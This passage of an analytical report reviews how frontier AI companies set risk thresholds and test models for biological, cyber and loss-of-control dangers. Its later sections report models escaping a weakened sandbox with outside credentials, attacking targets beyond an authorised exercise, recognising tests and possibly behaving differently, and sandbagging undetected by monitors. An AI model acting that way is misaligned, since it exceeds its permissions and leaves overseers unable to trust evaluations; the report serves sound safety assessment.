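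OpenAI's 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it operated. It also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. The revision lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other company. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it compares OpenAI only with a company that has already released a model without comparable safeguards.

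In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that by July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index had concluded that all four had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several prominent reviewers share its worries. Anthropic's own documents support the reviewers' conclusion about that company. The case against OpenAI is less clear, since its framework still requires it to halt at Critical.

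Oddly, the companies have paused work more since they reduced their commitments. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face breach and the evidence that Astra might be Critical, so the threshold seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

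Anthropic postponed the start of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*. Amodei called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The delay was costly, but a company that pauses at its own discretion can also decide when to resume, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

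### Words or numbers?

Companies have good reason to avoid fixed numbers, because tests go out of date quickly. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in its training data, and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. If the 2025 framework had defined Critical as a score on the original test, the definition would have been useless by the time OpenAI needed it.

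Companies can also set numerical standards that no one knows how to meet. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a safety buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model, so that testing would warn of a dangerous ability well before a model developed it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence.

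If the threshold is a published number, companies may also be tempted to keep their models' scores just below it, whereas on ordinary benchmarks they are tempted to train to the test to raise their scores. A company could remove the tested facts from its training data or make less effort to draw out the ability.

OpenAI's latest proposal relies partly on a measure that is precise but of little use for defining dangerous ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.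 OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also has no obvious connection to any particular danger, such as a model's ability to help a novice grow a virus.

The case against purely verbal thresholds is that no result can contradict them. If a company defines the line as "significant" help and then says its model gives only moderate help, a critic can disagree but can't show that the company broke its own rule. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its word. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

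The law gives companies reasons both to define thresholds precisely and to keep them vague. The European code of practice requires "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so the company's lawyers would presumably rather defend a threshold of "significant help" than a score of 60%. Stelling and colleagues note, though, that it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate documents for legal compliance, so the law may not cover some of the promises in their main frameworks.

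Most objections to numerical thresholds apply to putting them in the framework, where they have to last for years. A company could keep a verbal definition in the framework and choose a score for each model shortly before testing it, so the score would only have to last for one round of tests. To discourage training to the test, the company could give the score to an outside evaluator in advance and publish it with the results. OpenAI already chooses its indicative thresholds in advance, so it would mostly need to disclose them.

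Both leading companies are moving towards written arguments instead. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its long-term aim is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A good argument can include evidence that a single score would miss. But a company can also explain away almost any unwelcome result, unless it states beforehand which findings would defeat its argument.

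### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside rating of the frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria for good risk management, grouped under four headings. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, so a company can see exactly where it lost marks.

The scores are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues say this may be natural in such a young field, but they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by using practices that already exist.

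| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds are mainly part of risk analysis and evaluation, where companies gain least from copying others. A company can adopt the audit committee from banking, but nobody has yet written a very good threshold for it to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that analysing the risks of frontier AI may need methods that are still in development.

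They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Anthropic's score is for its older framework, which still included conditions for halting development. The new version drops the firm pledge to halt but adds Risk Reports and outside review, so it could score higher or lower.

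## Do the tests cover the right dangers and measure them well?

The table shows which dangers companies tested for in the flagship models that the Future of Life Institute examined for its July 2026 index. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released newer flagships since the index's evidence cutoff, so a "no" in the table is accurate only as of June.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
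|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two simulated influence campaigns |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, plus radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Experiment on human participants |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only social engineering, mostly under cyber |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deception only | Sycophancy only |
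| DeepSeek V4, Z.ai GLM 5, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 covered the same five domains. Meta has improved most. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no AI-research or misalignment tests for Llama 4 and almost no detail on the rest. Meta's report on Muse Spark has more than 50 pages on biology and chemistry, cyberattack and loss of control. xAI had no AI-research tests for Grok 4 or Grok 4.1.

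Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. But it presented the score as a sign of skill, while Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge how dangerous Opus 4.7 was.

The companies differ most on manipulation. Google DeepMind had people talk with a chatbot and compared how far their beliefs changed against a baseline that involved no AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the odds of a change by at most a factor of 3.6. If one person in ten would have changed their mind without AI, that increase would make it nearly three in ten. Google DeepMind judged this below its alert threshold.

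Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 plan and run two simulated campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country's politics. It varied how much the simulated platform resisted, and concluded that a human would still have to direct most of the steps. This measures whether a model can organise an operation but not whether it can change people's minds, which Google DeepMind tests. A real influence campaign needs both, so neither company has covered the whole danger.

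OpenAI reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5 because its Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. Its second framework does cover manipulation, so reporting none for later models would be harder to justify.

For loss of control, Google DeepMind used 4 challenges on stealth and 11 on situational awareness. OpenAI had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, look for strategic deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Results in this domain are especially hard to trust because a model that realises it is being tested can behave well for that reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox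 in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models before it to say it suspected an evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

### Biology tests, from quizzes to laboratories

To cause a pandemic, an attacker would have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, do months of laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen and release it without getting caught at any stage. A biology test covers a small part of this, usually in text.

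*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) reviewed eight companies' biology tests for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The table below shows the mix a year later, ordered from the least to the most realistic kind of test.

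| Kind of test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Troubleshooting of lab work | Yes | Yes, four sets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long tasks with tools | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Experts probing the model | 11 experts | Through outside evaluators | Yes | None reported | None reported |
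| Uplift trial | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.7 | None reported since GPT-5 | Cites an outside trial | None reported | None reported |

Multiple-choice tests cost little to run, and anyone can compare the scores. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg thought that many of them resembled a science quiz, perhaps because the set was meant to help developers make models forget hazardous facts. On such public question sets, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025, when scores were approaching the maximum. A low score on a test that is saturated in this way can still rule out danger from a weak model, but high scores don't distinguish strong models from stronger ones or show when one becomes dangerous.

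Troubleshooting questions are closer to the threat, because a novice's experiments will fail and the novice will need somebody to explain why. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers problems in complicated virology protocols, often with photographs, and its questions were chosen so that the answers aren't on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all used the test or questions like it, though xAI used only the text questions.

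In ProtocolQA, another common test, the model looks for errors inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench is a better test. It has three questions on each of 52 protocols that experts wrote down, and it concentrates on errors that people run into in the lab.

OpenAI also compares models with people more carefully than the others do. For GPT-5.5, it reported baselines from 19 PhD scientists on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench. The 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench was 36.4%. That score is useful, but with 12 people it depends on the two or three best performers.

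Long tasks test whether a model can do a piece of work rather than just answer questions about it. Anthropic gives its models extended virology assignments with search and biology software, and checks whether they could get around DNA suppliers' screening of orders. It worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on a test of biological sequence design. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on protein-design problems with 43 targets and a DNA-design problem with 11 regulatory proteins. These are ordinary research tasks that stand in for the skills needed to design a new threat.

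Such tasks also go out of date. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence, identifies an RNA-design task from May 2026 as the newest automated test for CB-2, the level at which a model could replace a scarce weapons specialist. Anthropic released several stronger models between May and the release of Mythos 5.1 in September. The test may still be good enough, but automated tests are the easiest to replace.

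Experts who probe a model for hours can notice things that aren't in any answer key. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemists score how much Opus 4.7 helped them and whether its plans were feasible. They found it good at combining published work but weak where a problem needed a new approach, and too confident that its steps would work. These findings are more informative than any benchmark score, though they depend on the judgment of 11 people. Google DeepMind's experts worked through scenarios for each stage of an attack and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web.

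### What happens when people try it

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who don't, instead of relying on expert judgment. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with running one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

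With groups this small, one unusually good participant can change the result. The scoring was also hard to follow. Ho and Berg noticed that the group without Claude scored 25%, and that Anthropic had set one of its danger thresholds at five times the baseline, which, taken literally, is 125%. Perhaps scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't give the range.

Anthropic reported a virology uplift trial in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and ran two more for Opus 4.6. In one of those, experts with PhDs tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise worked on a catastrophic scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, none produced a plan that graders considered both credible and heavily dependent on the model's help.

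Opus 4.7 had no uplift trial. The exercise with Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 32 participants, but the main results that Mowshowitz quotes from it are estimates by the participants and graders rather than measurements. People are poor judges of what they would have managed without help, and a control group would have shown how much the model helped. Anthropic is still ahead here, since none of the other four companies reported a trial of its own for the flagships in the table.

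All of these trials ended with a written plan. The best evidence about physical work comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

This result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist. It also gives reason to doubt that high scores on text-based tests translate into practical help, because models of that generation were already beating experts on many of them. But with groups of roughly equal size, the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate about 70% of the time, so it can't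 rule out a moderate benefit. It also can't show how much a model helps trained biologists, who are the people CB-2 is about.

The trial's other limitation is that it tested models older than every flagship in the tables above, and there is no comparable laboratory result for a 2026 model. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from what appears to be the same trial, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, to support its assessment of later Gemini models. The trial is relevant background, but it can't show that a newer model is safe.

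Before this trial appeared, Ho and Berg warned that laboratory trials can overstate or understate how easily an attacker would succeed. Trials can overstate it because organisers provide equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, often without attracting attention. They can understate it because they stop after a few weeks or months, while a determined attacker could continue for years.

Sceptics about AI-enabled bioweapons emphasise these physical obstacles, arguing that laboratory skill comes from practice rather than reading and that an attacker needs expensive facilities. Ho and Berg accept that companies' tests barely address either point, but they note that expert virologists don't treat hand skills as clearly more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models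 enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was right to add protections in 2025 because it couldn't rule this out. Their conclusion still seems right. The laboratory trial strengthens the sceptics' case about 2025 models, but newer models have improved a great deal and nobody has repeated the trial.

### Cyber tests after the puzzles ran out

Cyber tests can be much more realistic than biological ones, because a simulated computer network works much like a real one and testers don't have to grow organisms. But companies began with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model exploits a flaw to find hidden text. These are convenient because finding the text proves that the model succeeded. They are also unrealistic, because somebody has planted the flaw, the model knows there is one to find, and it can keep trying until the text appears.

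Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic used, with one attempt counted per puzzle. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's set of professional-level puzzles. By spring 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this kind. xAI still relied on Cybench and a set of multiple-choice questions for Grok 4.1. That was defensible while Grok scored well below human professionals, but xAI will need harder tests when Grok catches up.

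The companies have replaced the puzzles with real software flaws, simulated networks, and open-ended searches for unknown flaws. The table compares their test suites, using Anthropic's 2026 cards up to Mythos 5.2 and the June evidence for the others.

| Company | Known flaws in real software | Attacks with many steps | Open-ended search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CyberGym (1,507 tasks), Firefox, ExploitBench, ExploitGym (869 tasks), CVE Rediscovery (1,829 flaws) | CyScenarioBench, UK government ranges | Reports from partners such as Mozilla |
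| OpenAI | CVE-Bench (34 tasks) | 15 simulated networks, CyScenarioBench, UK government ranges | Yes, on widely used, hardened software |
| Google DeepMind | None reported | Simulated attacks covering seven attack patterns | None reported |
| Meta | "Complex real-world challenges" | None reported | None reported |
| xAI | None reported | None reported | None reported |

In tests on known flaws, a model must find or exploit a weakness already discovered in real software. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each, and gave half marks for partial control of the program. It added CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym when it tested Claude Opus 5 in July.

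These tests are already becoming too easy. By November, Mythos 5.2 had almost saturated ExploitBench, and Help Net Security reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published flaws in CVE Rediscovery, up from 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Contamination may explain some of these results. ExploitGym leaves more room for improvement, since Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of its 869 tasks. But not all the tasks are solvable, so nobody knows how close 341 is to the maximum.

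An attacker also has to turn a single flaw into control of a network. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 5 simulated networks, all of light or medium difficulty, and GPT-5.5 on 15, running each one 16 times. Google DeepMind began with 50 challenges in four skills, such as reconnaissance and building tools, and then added harder challenges that simulate complete attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a range where attacking a simulated company takes 32 steps. Long ranges are hard because errors accumulate. If Opus 4.7 had a 96% chance of success at each step, as it does on a Cybench puzzle, and no second tries, it would complete all 32 steps in only about 27% of runs. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often recover from a mistake, but accumulating errors are why a model can score nearly perfectly on puzzles and still fail to take over a network.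 One of the institute's simulated corporate networks would take a person more than ten hours to complete, and Opus 4.7 completed about five hours' worth of that work.

The institute's ranges also help compare companies, since it has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on them. Ho and Berg complained in 2025 that, apart from saturated public benchmarks, readers rarely learned how one company's model did on another company's test. This has improved in cyber, where Anthropic and OpenAI now also both use CyScenarioBench and ExploitBench. But a range is still a substitute for a real network. If nobody is defending the simulated network, a model can get full marks for a noisy attack that a real security team might have stopped early.

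Open-ended search is the type of test that most closely resembles the actual harm. OpenAI gives a model a lot of computing power and has it search for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, with a separate check on whether each finding is real. GPT-5.5 couldn't produce a complete working attack on such targets by itself, which is OpenAI's main reason for rating it below Critical. The Critical threshold is about unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so the test fits the claim unusually well.

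Anthropic's evidence fits its claim less well. According to Mowshowitz, the company says that Mythos 5.2 cannot yet run cyber operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development". Most of the company's benchmarks use flaws that people have already found, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model can develop anything new. The company's partners do supply some evidence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, and an unnamed security firm reported that other frontier models had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs it found. These bugs are in real software, but the results come from customers' reports in a product launch, and nobody knows how many bugs there were to find.

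Judging by these suites, OpenAI has the best cyber tests of the five companies, mainly because it runs its own networks and searches for unknown flaws. Anthropic has more tests and renews them often, but it relies on outsiders for the most realistic ones.

### Are these the right dangers?

Companies say little about why they test for some dangers and leave out others. OpenAI puts biology first because biological threats could be more severe. xAI gives the same reason and adds that models may make it much easier for people to start developing biological weapons. These are good reasons for ranking biology above cyberattack, but they don't explain why Google DeepMind tests for radiological and nuclear weapons while most of its competitors don't, or why only two companies ran tests devoted to manipulation. Anthropic did no chemical tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 but brought in two chemists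 for Opus 4.7. When a danger is missing from a company's tests, readers can't tell whether the company decided against testing for it or never considered it.

A company that tests only its general-purpose chatbots may also miss part of the biological danger. Ho and Berg suggest that language models mostly spread existing abilities to more people, while specialised tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, may do more to increase the worst possible harm.

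These tests don't address some harms that are already happening. The Future of Life Institute describes the use of AI in choosing military targets and a growing number of lawsuits over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. The institute defends the narrower focus by arguing that market forces often give companies enough reason to deal with routine risks, whereas rare catastrophes need deliberate foresight. That argument works fairly well for a faulty product whose maker loses customers, but less well for military targeting, where the customer wants the capability and the people harmed aren't customers. However, testing what the model can do wouldn't help much with military targeting, since everyone involved already knows it can do the job and the useful questions are about who may use it and for what.

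The companies' list at least resembles lists drawn up by others. A draft standard from Shanghai includes malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement. This agreement between American companies and Chinese standard-setters is some evidence that the list isn't arbitrary, although they may simply have read the same papers. A company could answer most of this criticism by publishing a page or two on which dangers it considered, which it decided not to test for, and why.

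## How hard do companies try to bring out what a model can do?

A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Almost any model will look bad at hacking if it gets one try, no command line and little time to reason. The company's testers have to finish before the release, but a real attacker can retry failures, add tools and learn tricks from other attackers for months afterward.

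Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. It matters most when a company wants to rule out a danger, because even a test with little elicitation can show that a danger exists. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety claims, criticized their 2025 reports partly for weak elicitation.

### Thinking time and repeated attempts

Testers can let a model use more computing power while it works, usually by letting it reason for longer. This can raise its score substantially. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and it measures general problem-solving rather than anything dangerous.

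More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low reasoning effort. Deep Think mode gives Gemini 3.1 Pro more computing power, but the model did significantly worse with it than without it on Google DeepMind's cyber tests. Testers need to try several settings and report the best result.

They can also give the model several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

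$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because the model fails overall only if it fails k times in a row. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@12 of about 72% and a pass@30 of about 96%.

Readers can't use this formula to convert one company's score into another's, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is still 10%, but its pass@30 is only about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

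Testers usually estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs. If c out of n runs succeed, the standard estimate is the chance that k runs picked at random include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

OpenAI ran each of its hacking puzzles 16 times to calculate pass@12 for GPT-5.5. By the standard estimate, a puzzle solved once in 16 runs counts as 75% solved, and one solved twice counts as 95%.

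The right number of attempts depends on the attack. A hacker can often see at once whether an exploit worked and easily retry, so allowing many attempts makes sense, although failed attempts on a defended network may set off an alarm. A novice with 30 different laboratory protocols can't tell which one is right, and testing each could take weeks, so pass@30 would exaggerate the danger. For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI in 2025 used consensus@32, which takes the model's most common answer out of 32, so nobody has to recognise the correct one.

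The table gives the numbers of attempts that the Future of Life Institute and its 2025 comparison found in the companies' reports.

| Company | 2025 | Mid-2026 flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking puzzles pass@30, long virology tasks pass@5 | Cybench 10 trials per puzzle, CyberGym pass@1 |
| OpenAI | Hacking puzzles pass@12, AI-research tasks often pass@1 | Hacking puzzles pass@12, CVE-Bench pass@1, protein design pass@4 |
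| Meta | None reported | Cybench from pass@1 to pass@30 |
| Google DeepMind | None reported | None reported |
| xAI | None reported | None reported |

Even the institute is inconsistent about these numbers, describing Anthropic's Cybench result for Opus 4.7 as pass@1 in two places and as pass@10 in a third. Pass@1 is probably right. A pass@1 of 96% means that the model succeeds in 96% of its attempts, whereas a model that succeeds in only about 28% of its attempts could reach a pass@10 of 96%.

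Launch announcements need to be read with the same care. The programmer Simon Willison lists Astra's score on a reverse-engineering test as 99.2% "within four attempts". A model could reach that score with a 70% chance of success on each attempt.

Meta's choice is the most informative because it shows how the score changes as attempts increase. If pass@30 is barely above pass@10, further attempts would probably add little. If the score is still rising at 30 attempts, the company hasn't found the model's limit.

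### The software around the model

On long tasks, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that determines what the model can do and how much of its earlier work it can still see. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest moves.

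OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize tested Astra on two harnesses in September. On the standard harness, where the model has to choose which notes to carry forward, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. On a harness that used OpenAI's own context management, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% on the OpenAI harness, well above its best result on the standard harness.

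ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies fairly. People who compare scores still have to check which harness produced them. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%.

For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because retained reasoning and compaction are settings in OpenAI's ordinary programming interface that an attacker with an account can turn on. If a company had set its danger threshold at 80% on such a test, Astra would have fallen below it on one harness and reached it on the other.

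All the companies except xAI go beyond a bare chat window for some tests. xAI reports no scaffolds for Grok 4.1. Anthropic gives its models biology software and search tools, and OpenAI gives its models a Linux machine with hacking tools already installed. Google DeepMind built a scaffold for its cyber tests that makes the model plan in stages, but for its AI research tests it used a METR scaffold with minimal changes. That makes the AI research tests easier for outsiders to repeat, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how much of a model's ability a generic scaffold might miss. Meta ran its most sensitive biology and chemistry tests on isolated computers without external tools, and it rightly calls those results a lower-bound estimate.

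### Removing refusals and training further

Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so companies test helpful-only models. In July, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 on simulated influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, so its result didn't measure its ability. The helpful-only version took part but was still well below the level needed to run an operation by itself.

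Testers can go further and train the model on tasks similar to those in the test. This may bring out abilities that prompts miss, and it imitates what an attacker could do with a stolen model. The European code of practice lists such fine-tuning among its examples of good elicitation. But the Future of Life Institute found no such fine-tuning in Anthropic's or OpenAI's reports in 2025, and its 2026 comparison of nine companies lists none. The omission is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

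### What the companies report doing

The table covers the same mid-2026 flagships, again as the Future of Life Institute describes them. The last row lists tests that an outsider could at least roughly repeat.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing or attempts | Yes | Yes | Deep Think mode | Yes | None reported |
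| Tools and scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in some biology and chemistry tests | None reported |
| Version with few or no refusals | Biology, AI research, influence campaigns | Cyber and biology, mainly for outside testers | None reported | Biology, chemistry, social engineering | Yes |
| Further training on similar tasks | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
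| Repeatable by outsiders | Cybench, CyberGym | CVE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | AI-research tasks with METR's scaffold | Cybench at several attempt counts | Public question sets, Cybench |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach the adequate level for elicitation. Each reports testing a "helpful-only" version of its model, with refusals removed or reduced, and giving it suitable tools and several attempts. Google DeepMind falls short on the evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it reports no helpful-only version. xAI also falls short because it reports a helpful-only version but not the tools or repeated attempts. This is still more than it disclosed for Grok 4, when it reported nothing about elicitation. No company reaches the strong level, because none reports further training the model on tasks similar to those in the tests.

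An outsider who repeats one of these tests will usually get a lower bound on what the model can do. A researcher with an ordinary account has the release version, whose refusals and filters may explain a lower score than the company's. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI addressed much of this problem by giving it a "railfree" version of the model, the raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the scaffold OpenAI uses for coding.

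### Ability without safeguards, risk with them

A company needs to test its model both without safeguards, to find out what an attacker could do if they failed, and with safeguards, to find out how likely they are to fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most companies for reporting only one of the two.

Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

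Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but it answered only about 45% of the chemistry questions. Judged on refusals alone, it would have looked much like o1, but someone who got past o1's refusals would have a more knowledgeable assistant. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They admit that their study demonstrates the method rather than assessing safety.

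Meta's report on Muse Spark is a good recent example of rating a model both with and without safeguards. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological weapons risk as high without them and moderate or lower with them. Readers who trust the safeguards can use the lower rating, and those who expect someone to steal the model or get past its filters can use the higher one.

### Models that recognise a test

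Extra effort doesn't help much if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. For Astra's system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks and found signs of such suspicion in the models' written reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research found them far more often in its own scenarios, rising from 41.1% of samples at Astra's second-highest reasoning setting to 50.6% at the highest.

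When a model suspects it is being tested, this mostly undermines tests of what it is inclined to do, rather than what it can do. OpenAI announced at Astra's launch that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test based on the Hugging Face breach, compared with 48% for Sol. But according to the system card, in what appears to be the same test, the models reasoned unusually often about how OpenAI was testing them. Astra mostly wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible. The 0% result is good news, but it may partly reflect that suspicion. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its scenarios were not substantial evidence either way.

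Alarming results can also be weaker evidence of danger if the model suspected its surroundings were fake. The UK AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise, none of them real. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behavior. A model that attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake is less worrying than one that would attack any target.

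OpenAI also compared the two models on only the coding tasks where neither had voiced suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks. The check is useful, but it misses suspicion that a model doesn't voice. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

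### Models that may underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, is a concern in tests of ability because the model gets the same score as one that can't do the task. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when instructed to without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. A company therefore can't put much weight on its monitors finding nothing, though the result doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being instructed to.

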